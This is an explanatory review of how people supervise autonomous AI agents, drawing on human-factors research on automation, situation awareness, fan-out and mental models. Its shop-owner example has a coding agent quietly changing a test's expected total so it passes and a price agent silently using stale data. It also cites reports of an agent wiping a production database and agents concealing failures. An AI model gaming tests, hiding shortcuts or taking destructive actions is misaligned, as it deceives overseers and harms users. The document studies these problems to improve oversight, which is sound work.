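# Interfaces for supervising autonomous AI agents, and how users understand what the agents do

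## Agents that work unattended and the displays used to watch them

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, without a person telling it each step. Agents now work for minutes or hours at a time, often several at once, while the person who started them does something else. That person still has to know what the agents are doing, notice when one needs help, and decide whether the result is good. Some displays show the work as a running conversation, as chatbots do. Others show a dashboard, a task list or a log of changes first and make the conversation secondary.

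A chatbot replies to a message with text, while an agent told to "fix the discount bug" opens files, runs programs and makes changes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents by their tools for taking actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. In practice the distinction is not sharp, because chatbots use tools too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counted tool use in two OpenAI products over a week in June 2026. At least one external tool was used in 60.3% of exchanges with the agent Codex and 21.9% of exchanges with the chatbot ChatGPT.

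An agent runs a language model in a loop. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop, drawing on 43 developers' everyday use of Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The model reads the request and issues a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The agent adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer instead of another tool call. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents typically start by reading and searching, and only later edit files and build the program.

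A trace is the full record of a run. It contains the user's messages, the agent's messages and reasoning text, every tool call and its result, and screenshots if the agent works on a screen. Parts of a trace may be unreadable. For example, Claude Code and Codex encrypt the reasoning text in their logs.

### From operator to supervisor

An agent works in the background when it goes through this loop with nobody watching, often on a remote machine. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a developer can assign a reported bug to an agent and leave. The agent works in a temporary environment and then opens a pull request, a proposed change for the developer to accept or refuse. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 such sessions from public projects, and those with a usable log averaged 45.6 tool calls. A developer who looks only at the pull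 request sees the changed code, a description and any discussion. The log records which files the agent read, which commands it ran and how it responded when a test failed.

Most requests are still short. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 38 seconds and two tool calls per request. The averages are higher, 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, because a few runs are very long; one request in a hundred took more than about 44 minutes. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

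People also run agents side by side. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at once at some point each week. The extreme cases are inside OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the heaviest 1% of daily users there generate more than 60 hours of agent work per day.

Nobody can direct sixty hours of agent work a day step by step. By default, Claude Code users approve each action before it happens, but they do this less as they gain experience. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible,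 though interruption counts don't measure how closely users watch the rest of the time.

Overseeing agents is a form of what human-factors researchers call supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed, instead of operating it by hand. A plant operator who sets a target temperature and watches the gauges is doing this, and so is a developer with three agents running. A known hazard is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who watch automation instead of doing the task lose awareness and skill.

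In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of agents' successful runs on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents also stop on their own to ask the user for input, and then do nothing further until somebody notices. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 12% were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to seek approval for an action.

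### How much there is to read

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to read what it writes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical prompt led to about five actions and 600 words when a classifier rated the user a novice at the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert figure for a single user task as if it applied to all users.

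Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies that first appeared in 2019, estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At that rate, if three agents each answer a prompt with 2,400 words, reading the answers takes about half an hour. The estimate is for ordinary prose, and agents' output is partly code, so a reader who wants to understand all of it probably needs longer.

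A second comparison uses tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Long and colleagues set agents' output of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second against a human reading speed of 5.3, which would make an agent six to nine times faster than its reader. The agent figures are medians from Zhu and colleagues, the lower for Codex and the higher for Claude. The comparison needs care because these figures include hidden reasoning that the user never sees and cover only the time when the model is generating text. Tools take up more than half of the time a request lasts. Dividing all the output in *TraceLab* by all the response time gives about 19 tokens per second, or three and a half times reading speed, and this still includes the hidden reasoning.

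The trace also includes what the agent reads, not only what it writes. In the median step Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model wrote 214 tokens and received 875 new tokens of input, such as file contents and test results. A person can follow a 38-second request as it happens, but reading everything from a long run, or from several at once, would use up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

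### One situation in three displays

Suppose the owner of a small online shop starts three agents at 10:00, goes into a meeting and comes back at 10:40. The bug agent is investigating why the checkout applies a discount code twice. The price agent is comparing label printers from six suppliers. The invoice agent is moving last year's invoices to new storage. At 10:07 it reaches a folder it has no permission to open, asks for access and stops.

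A conversational history shows the trace, or most of it, as a chat in chronological order. The bug agent's history opens with the owner's request. It then lists the names of eleven files, followed by long excerpts from them and the agent's theory that two parts of the program each subtract the discount. The agent removes one subtraction, and a test fails. It tries another fix, and the same test fails. At 10:24 it changes the test's expected total, saying in one line that the old figure was out of date, and the test passes. The history continues with several hundred lines of output from a larger test run.

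This format clearly shows the order of events and the stated reasons. A patient reader will notice the altered test and wonder about it, but it is hard to find. The history also covers only one agent at a time, so an owner who starts with the bug agent may read for ten minutes before reaching the invoice agent's request at the bottom of a different conversation.

A status display is a dashboard, board or task list that shows the present state of each task:

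| Task | State | Latest activity | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move invoices | Waiting for you | Needs access to the accounts folder | 10:07 |
| Fix double discount | Running | Running all tests | 10:26 |
| Compare label printers | Running | Four of six suppliers done | 10:34 |

The owner can see within seconds that the invoice agent has been idle for 33 minutes, but the table does not show the altered test. It lists an agent as "running" whether the agent is on the right track or has gone wrong, and "done" would mean only that the agent had reported finishing. Long and colleagues designed their own dashboard to address this gap. When an agent reports completion, the display prompts the developer to check the result before the task moves to the "done" column.

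A change log is a filtered, sortable list of significant events, each with a link to the thing that changed:

| Time | Agent | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:34 | Price | Added fourth supplier | Comparison sheet |
| 10:24 | Bug | Changed expected total in a test | Test file |
| 10:19 | Price | Added third supplier | Comparison sheet |
| 10:15 | Bug | Removed a discount calculation | Checkout file |
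| 10:07 | Invoice | Asked for access and stopped | Permission request |
| 10:05 | Invoice | Moved 212 invoices | Storage folder |

In this log, the edit to the test is one of six rows, and viewing it takes a click. The log omits everything that changed nothing, including the two failed tests and the agent's reason for altering the third attempt's target. At 10:19 the price agent could not load a supplier's page and took the price from a year-old copy, but the log records only the new row in the sheet, not the failed page load. The invoice agent's stop appears only because the log's designer chose to count a stop as an event, and newer entries have already pushed it down the list.

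Real tools, including current products, combine these formats in different ways. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard of all sessions in which the user can open a single run as an activity feed, a timeline or a stream of terminal commands. The formats still differ in what the user sees first and how much work it takes to reach the rest.

### Six supervisory tasks

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to explain and predict what the system does. The shop owner's mental model may include the belief, picked up from earlier runs, that agents always stop when they lack information. The year-old price shows that this belief is wrong.

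Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An owner has all three if they see the word "waiting", realise that the transfer has not moved for half an hour and expect it to miss the noon deadline. An owner can have a good mental model and poor situation awareness, for instance after a long meeting.

The owner's work at 10:40 breaks down into six tasks:

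1. Noticing that an agent needs attention. This depends on an intervention cue, a signal that an agent has finished, stalled, failed or needs an answer.
2. Knowing what each agent is doing, including the agents that need nothing at the moment.
3. Catching up after an absence, which means working out what happened between 10:00 and 10:40 and which parts of it still matter.
4. Judging whether the work is right, or verification. It applies to the result and to the way the agent got there, since a passing test is worth little if the agent rewrote the test. Accepting output that is wrong is overreliance.
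5. Predicting what the agent will do, for example whether the price agent will use another old page if the fifth supplier's site is down.
6. Redirecting the agent: telling it to restore the test and look for the second subtraction, in terms that lead to a better attempt.

The best display for the shop owner depends on the task. The status table is by far the best for noticing the stopped agent, but it is nearly useless for judging the bug fix. The change log shows the suspicious edit, and the conversational history contains the agent's explanation for it. To redirect the price agent, the owner needs to know where the third price came from, and only the history includes that.

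Long and colleagues found a similar split when they tested a real tool. They had 16 developers run coding agents in parallel, with and without ParallelPilot, which combines a planning screen, a log and a status dashboard. On a seven-point scale, the developers' ratings of how well they noticed agents that had finished, stalled or needed input rose from 3.63 without the tool to 6.19 with it. Their sense of control rose from 3.94 to 4.31, a difference too small to separate from chance. A single overall score would have hidden the difference between these two results. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the setup without it. These are self-ratings from 20-minute blocks in which nobody had to review the code, so they are weak evidence of how well the developers would have caught a mistake.

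## Theories of supervision and why watching automation is hard

Most of the theory about watching AI agents comes from refineries, power stations and cockpits, where people have supervised automatic machinery for decades. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied remotely operated robots, divided the supervisor's work into five functions in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). Researchers extended the list to coding agents in 2026.

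### What a supervisor needs to see

Applied to the shop owner and the three agents, Sheridan's functions look like this:

| Function | What the owner does | What a display has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides which jobs to delegate | What the agent can do, and which files and accounts it can reach |
| Teach | Writes the instructions and limits | How the agent has interpreted them |
| Monitor | Checks that work is going to plan | The present state next to the expected one |
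| Intervene | Answers, stops or replaces the agent | What the agent has changed, and which changes the owner can undo |
| Learn | Adjusts the next assignment | How earlier runs went and whether their results held up |

A dashboard of task states mainly helps with monitoring. In a process plant, monitoring also covers much of quality control, because a gauge shows whether a tank set to 80 degrees is at 80. The discount repair has no equivalent reading. Sheridan's list has no separate entry for judging finished work, which may be the largest part of supervising AI agents.

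*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve challenges in communication between users and agents built on language models. The list is based on the researchers' experience of building agents and on earlier research, and was not tested in an experiment. Five challenges concern what the user needs to learn from the agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had, and whether it achieved the goal. Three concern what the agent needs to learn from the user: the goal, the user's preferences, and what to do differently next time. The other four apply throughout: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing the level of detail, and deciding which past interactions matter.

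Much of this fits Sheridan's functions, but verification and side effects get far more weight. In one of their examples, an agent asked to fix a bug might misunderstand the bug, neglect the tests, open a security hole, remove an unrelated feature, or write a fix so convoluted that it takes a long time to review.

Mica Endsley, the engineer behind the standard theory of situation awareness, divided it into three levels in 1995: perception (what is happening), comprehension (what it means) and projection (what comes next). An interface can support perception by showing current values. For comprehension, users need to see those values next to the goal, as in "212 of 1,900 invoices moved", and for projection they need a rate or a forecast. A pilot can read every instrument correctly and still lack comprehension, for example by mistaking which mode the autopilot is in.

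### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic argument that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. An experienced operator who has spent long enough only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people retain what they use and get feedback on. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

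The operator also has to know what is happening at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who comes in response to an alarm has no such warm-up and must act on very little information.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The worst problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but still expects the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".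 No human can check the decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Some of this transfers poorly to AI agents. The half-hour limit applies to watching a quiet gauge, whereas an agent's trace is full of events, most of them unimportant. The shop owner also doesn't have to check the discount repair as fast as the agent wrote it. Trying a few orders with a discount code takes minutes and can wait until the afternoon. Supervision is no longer impossible when checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. The points about fading skills and taking over without context apply to agents almost unchanged.

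Bainbridge's remedies included displays that show target values alongside actual ones. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault hides the fault until it is out of control. If people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should also decide by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient, a trade-off that agent developers also face.

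### Norman's reply

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, agreed with the diagnosis but blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. On another flight, fuel was pouring out of one wing while the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, so the captain sent him to look at the wing and then noticed that the wheel was cocked to the right.

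A third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The first officer had remarked that the approach was too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied to anything. His silence had the same effect as an autopilot's. Norman then imagined the two automation cases with a human first officer at the controls, who would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

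Norman's three incidents and thought experiment do not show how much of the problem comes from poor feedback. The Cape Cod crash shows that missing feedback can contribute to an accident even when no automation is involved, but automation may still cause harm of its own. Norman conceded that relying on automation may wear down manual skills, which better feedback would not restore.

It matters more for display design that the crews already had the information. The control wheel did turn. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel's position, despite having read the accident report. The bug agent's one-line remark that the test's expected total was out of date was similarly available in the trace and easy to miss.

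Norman wanted automation that comments on its own difficulties as a colleague would, without nagging, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to build it. Language models can now produce any number of such comments, but choosing which ones deserve the owner's attention is still an unsolved problem. In a later essay about self-driving cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent.

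### The out-of-the-loop experiments

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions for car journeys with an expert system, a program that recommends choices by applying rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: deciding alone, deciding with a recommendation, approving the system's choice before it took effect, being able to veto that choice, and having no say. When the expert system then failed, participants had to decide for themselves. They decided more slowly after working with automation, particularly full automation, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Participants lost less situation awareness when they had kept some control.

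Participants' comprehension declined. They could still report the basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively making decisions to passively receiving them. If so, better feedback can only partly solve the problem, because reading feedback is also passive. The result also weakens the case for simple status tables, which help most with perception, the level that participants maintained.

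Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a better way to divide work between people and automation. Thirty university students tried to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and the study compared ten levels of automation. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation returned full control to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

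The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they devised strategies jointly with the computer. Manual control let the most boxes slip through. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that automating the execution of the strategy helped most in normal operation but hurt recovery when the automation stopped.

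*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes only a few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people, with "somewhat mixed results". Delegating a whole job to an AI agent is near the top of Kaber and Endsley's ten-level scale of automation. At level nine, the computer generates the options, selects one and carries it out, and the person's only role is to share the monitoring.

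### Showing reasons and expectations

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned Endsley's three levels into a guide for designing displays, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model (2014). At level 1, the display shows the agent's goal, its current state and the action it intends to take. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and what it is unsure of. For the price agent, the display might show "collecting the third price" at level 1, "using a saved copy because the page did not load" at level 2 and "this price may be out of date" at level 3. An owner who saw the last two messages would hardly need to read the trace.

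Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the levels with people managing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed basic plan information, another added reasons, and a third added both reasons and projections. In three missions per block, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more information, participants performed better and their trust rose. They took no longer to respond and reported no more workload.

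More information about an agent's reasoning doesn't always help the person supervising it. Wright and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy with a route-planning agent whose suggestions were correct about two thirds of the time. People who saw the agent's reasons performed better and were less likely to accept bad suggestions than people who saw none. A third group, which saw more detail about the reasoning, performed worse and was more likely to accept bad suggestions than the group that saw only the reasons.

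In both experiments, participants decided whether to follow each of the agent's suggestions, unlike an owner who returns after 40 minutes of completed actions. The agents were also purpose-built planners rather than language models. A language model's written reasons may not match what led to its action, so a level 2 display built from them could mislead.

### How many agents one person can supervise

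The measure called fan-out comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) built it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it going properly again. During one robot's neglect time, the person can attend to NT / IT others. Adding the first robot gives:

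fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of a person's attention, that person can supervise at most 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. Each agent needs 3 minutes of attention in every 15, so five agents fill the person's time completely.

Olsen and Wood (2004) instead divided the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The two formulas give the same result if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. If it stands idle for those 3 minutes, as an agent waiting for an answer does, the active time is 12 minutes and the result is 4. The person can still look after five agents, but on average only four are working.

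Cummings and Mitchell (2008), studying operators of several drones, added waiting time (WT) to the denominator. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In simplified form:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits unnoticed for one minute, the formula gives 12 / (3 + 1) + 1 = 4 agents. Putting the minute in the denominator counts it as the owner's time, which is fair if the owner spends it opening conversations to find out which agent is stuck. If the owner spends it usefully on another agent, the only effect is that each cycle takes 16 minutes instead of 15. Five agents then do the work of 3.75 continuously running ones instead of 4, a loss of about 6%. The drop from five agents to four is therefore close to a worst case.

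A status display that eliminated the unnoticed minute would bring the fan-out back to five, but it would not improve the owner's judgement. The owner would still need 3 minutes to read each result, judge it and write the next instruction. One agent would also still have to wait whenever two finished together.

A fan-out figure means little without an error rate, because careless checking raises it. An owner who spends one minute checking each result instead of three gets a fan-out of 13. Neglect time is also easy to overestimate if nobody notices when quality drops. The price agent, with its year-old price, would appear safe to leave alone.

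The formula gives a low fan-out for most current coding requests. In the usage data from Zhu and colleagues, the average request ran for 4.3 minutes and the median request for 38 seconds. If a user took 3 minutes to deal with each answer, the fan-out would be about 2.4 for the average request and 1.2 for the median. Running many agents at once therefore makes sense mainly for the few long jobs, or for users who spend very little time on each answer.

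### Does supervising agents erode the ability to supervise?

Fan-out treats the supervisor's ability as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that this ability declines as people use agents. They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that the way companies now build and deploy agents harms effective oversight. Their argument has five premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

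1. People need to oversee agents while they run, because agents can do costly or irreversible things, testing cannot cover every failure, and reviewing outputs misses errors. The evidence on failures is largely about agents, including a report of one that wiped a production database and research in which agents concealed that they had failed. The evidence on reviewing outputs is less direct and includes a 2021 study of AI-assisted decisions.
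2. The job exceeds what people can do with current interfaces. Users pursue their own goal while approving actions, following the plan and remembering what the agent has done. This premise has the most direct support, chiefly a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of developers overseeing coding agents. Some of those developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. The sources for "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, are weaker: an Anthropic engineering post, a working paper, a website with no identified author, and a 2013 study of unmanned vehicles.
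3. Under this load, people tend to accept what the system proposes. The evidence comes mostly from older automation and from decision aids that make one recommendation at a time.
4. Continued use wears down the skills that oversight needs. Here Mitchell and colleagues rely on the out-of-the-loop research and on newer AI tools that are not agents. They cite an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model.
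5. Poor oversight then makes agents harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. Their nearest evidence is about chatbots that flatter users, and they cite no demonstration of the whole loop in agents.

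The most important gap is in the fourth premise, because the conclusion depends on people getting worse over time. Anthropic's usage data don't fit a simple decline well, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do. But the data don't refute a decline either, because people who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may differ from those who quit, and users who interrupt often aren't necessarily catching errors.

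Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Neither side has long-term data on agent users.

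Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that alignment, meaning training AI systems to do what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has shown this, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of tired reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and more transparency will solve the problem. Their proposals include presenting related changes together for review and requiring explicit checks before consequential actions. But they add that explanations can be wrong or bias the reader, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give users expertise they lack. To address fatigue and missing expertise, they want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

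They also suggest planting known errors in agents' output to see whether reviewers catch them, citing research on airport baggage screening, where screeners are shown artificial threat images. This would measure how well reviewers check the output, which fan-out does not measure. But in 1983 Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because operators would learn not to trust the computer.

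## How people form mental models of automated systems

A supervisor who cannot watch everything an agent does predicts the rest. The shop owner believed that agents always stop when they lack information, and this had been true on every earlier run where the owner could see what happened.

*Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) draws on observations of people using pocket calculators. Their mental models of the calculators were incomplete, and they forgot details and confused one calculator with another. They were also bad at using these models to predict what a sequence of keys would do. Some pressed the clear key several times when once was enough. Norman saw this as a way to save effort, since pressing extra keys is easier than remembering which calculator needs them. A user who ends every request to an agent with "and check your work carefully" may be saving effort in the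 same way.

### What a mental model contains

A structural model covers how a system works inside, and a functional model covers what it does in use. Most drivers know that pressing the brake harder stops the car sooner, but few could explain the hydraulics. A user with a structural model of an agent knows that the result of each tool call goes back into the language model before the next call. A user with a functional model knows that the agent asks before it deletes files.

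Norman also distinguished the designer's model from the user's. Designers cannot pass their model of how the system works directly to users, who see only what Norman called the system image: the display, the instructions and the system's behaviour. Suppose the screen shows only the word "done", which the designer uses to mean that the agent has sent its final message. The shop owner reasonably takes it to mean that the discount bug is gone.

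Users build their mental models from instruction, experience, the display and analogy. A user may have read in a product guide that the agent asks for permission before it opens a new folder. They also draw on what they noticed during earlier runs. A status table that lists each agent as running, waiting or done suggests that an agent is always in one of those three states. Users fill in the rest by analogy, most readily with a human assistant, because they type requests in English and get replies in English.

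### Teaching people how a device works

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) used a small control panel to test whether knowing how a device works helps people learn to operate it. They explained that such knowledge might be useless, since almost everyone can make a telephone call without knowing how the network connects it. A version of the work appeared in *Cognitive Science* in 1984.

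In one experiment, forty participants learned to operate a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. They learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them learned by rote, while the other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank", a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. In the diagram, energy flowed from the ship to a booster, from the booster to two accumulators, and from whichever accumulator the knob selected to the phasers.

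Participants who had studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the rote group, and made about half as many errors while learning. A week later, they performed the right procedure on 78% of trials, compared with 71% for the rote group. They were also better at finding shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had put useless steps into some procedures, such as trying to fire when a light already showed that the booster was dead. After a week, the diagram group skipped these steps 48% of the time, compared with 16% for the rote group.

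Learning the diagram took 1,141 seconds on average and saved only about 760 seconds of training across the ten procedures. Someone who needed just those ten would have to recover the remaining six minutes through better recall and faster operation.

Knowing the diagram also made one error more common. People in that group sometimes concluded, without ever pressing the firing button, that the device could not be made to work. Kieras and Bovair's percentages imply that this happened about 49 times, against 15 in the rote group, although the rote group made far more errors in total. Both groups did badly when the phasers themselves had failed. At least 80% of each group tried the other accumulator, even though a light showed that the main one was fine and switching was therefore pointless. They had apparently reduced the malfunction procedures to the single rule of switching accumulators whenever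 the device didn't work.

In a second experiment, ten people worked out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had the diagram found a working procedure in 7.4 actions on average, against a minimum of 7. Four of the five without it started with a procedure that needed only 5 actions, but they took 26 on average to find it. On the first pass through the malfunctions, the averages were 9.2 actions with the diagram and 23.1 without. By the last pass they were 8.4 and 8.2. The people without the diagram had caught up by trial and error, on a panel where pressing a wrong button did no harm. Trial and error is a worse way to learn when a mistake could damage real records, such as last year's invoices.

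Kieras and Bovair explain that a structural model helps when people can use it to infer what to do. The model can be shallow. The useful part was knowing which control sends energy where and which light belongs to which component. Nobody in the experiment learned how an accumulator works, and Kieras adds, in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, that the *Star Trek* story didn't matter either. By this standard, one sentence saying that the price agent uses a saved copy when a page does not load would help the shop owner far more than a lecture on neural networks.

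### Teaching people how an AI works

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tried similar teaching with an AI writing assistant, and it backfired. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools. Each watched one of two videos and then wrote a cover letter with the assistant. The functional video lasted about four minutes and explained how to use the assistant. The structural video lasted about nine and also covered how it worked, explaining that a language model proposes likely continuations of the text and the software filters them before showing any. Pressing Tab brought up as many as five suggestions, and the researchers had rigged the assistant so that two in every five contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

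The researchers expected the structural video to make people more careful. In a pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions that the structural group accepted contained errors, compared with 22% in the functional group. The main experiment showed the opposite pattern. The structural group knew more about how the assistant worked, but they accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and the grammar checker Grammarly flagged more errors per word in their letters, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.67). The groups did not differ measurably in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted or how much they edited them. Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone were also similar.

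Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust, meaning that people who felt they understood the assistant relied on it too much. The result fits this explanation, but there are other possibilities. The count of accepted errors came from an exploratory analysis that was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Two thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group, although a check found no clear effect of native language. The structural video was also five minutes longer, and its mention of filtering may have led participants to think the software had already checked the suggestions for mistakes.

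Kieras and Bovair's account explains more simply why the extra knowledge didn't help, though not why it hurt. People who knew where the energy flowed could work out which button to press, but knowing that a language model continues the text does not help anyone spot a missing apostrophe. All the participants said in interviews that they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so a better understanding of how the model worked was not what they lacked when they accepted a suggestion.

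Structural explanations can still be worthwhile. Rismani and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and colleagues on a music recommender, where explaining how the system worked gave people more accurate models of it and made them more satisfied with its choices. But satisfaction is a different goal from oversight. People can use an explanation directly when they steer a recommender towards better songs, while someone checking a cover letter mostly needs to read the letter carefully.

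### What pilots learned from experience

An airliner's flight management computer is an older system similar to an AI agent. Pilots enter a route with altitudes and speeds, and the computer then controls the aircraft through a long sequence of steps. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports three studies of how well pilots understood this computer on the Boeing 737-300.

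In a survey of 887 pilots at one airline, 135 replied and described times when the aircraft's computer had surprised them. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate what the computer would do to stay on it. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the planned altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while they worked out why. It then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

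Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train in a simulator. The crews soon mastered what the researchers call "recipes" for standard tasks, but their understanding was not as deep. A pilot could describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff yet be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the computer, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods had built problems into the flight, and they asked questions during its quiet stretches. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. The unusual situations went much worse:

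- Asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which would otherwise push the engines back up to takeoff power. Of the four who did mention it, one thought it was just standard procedure.
- Asked how to leave the automatic approach mode during the final descent, 14 suggested at least one method that would not have worked. In a real flight, such a request might come because another aircraft was in the way.
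- When the radio signal that guides the final descent failed, its symbols vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

Experience had helped pilots in some ways. To join a course at low altitude, 93% of the experienced pilots chose a simple control panel, which let them keep their eyes up, while five of the six newer pilots chose to type the course into the computer. But experience had not filled the gaps in their understanding of unusual situations.

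### Why rare events drop out

After the simulated flight, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had little reason to discover such gaps during ordinary flying because they could rely on a few familiar methods and switch to the simpler panel whenever the computer became confusing. Situations that would have exposed the gaps seldom came up.

Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots were overconfident, because the simulator revealed more serious problems than the surveys had led them to expect. The simulator and the surveys involved different groups of pilots, so the comparison is only suggestive. If they are right, asking users whether they understand their agents will overestimate how well they do.

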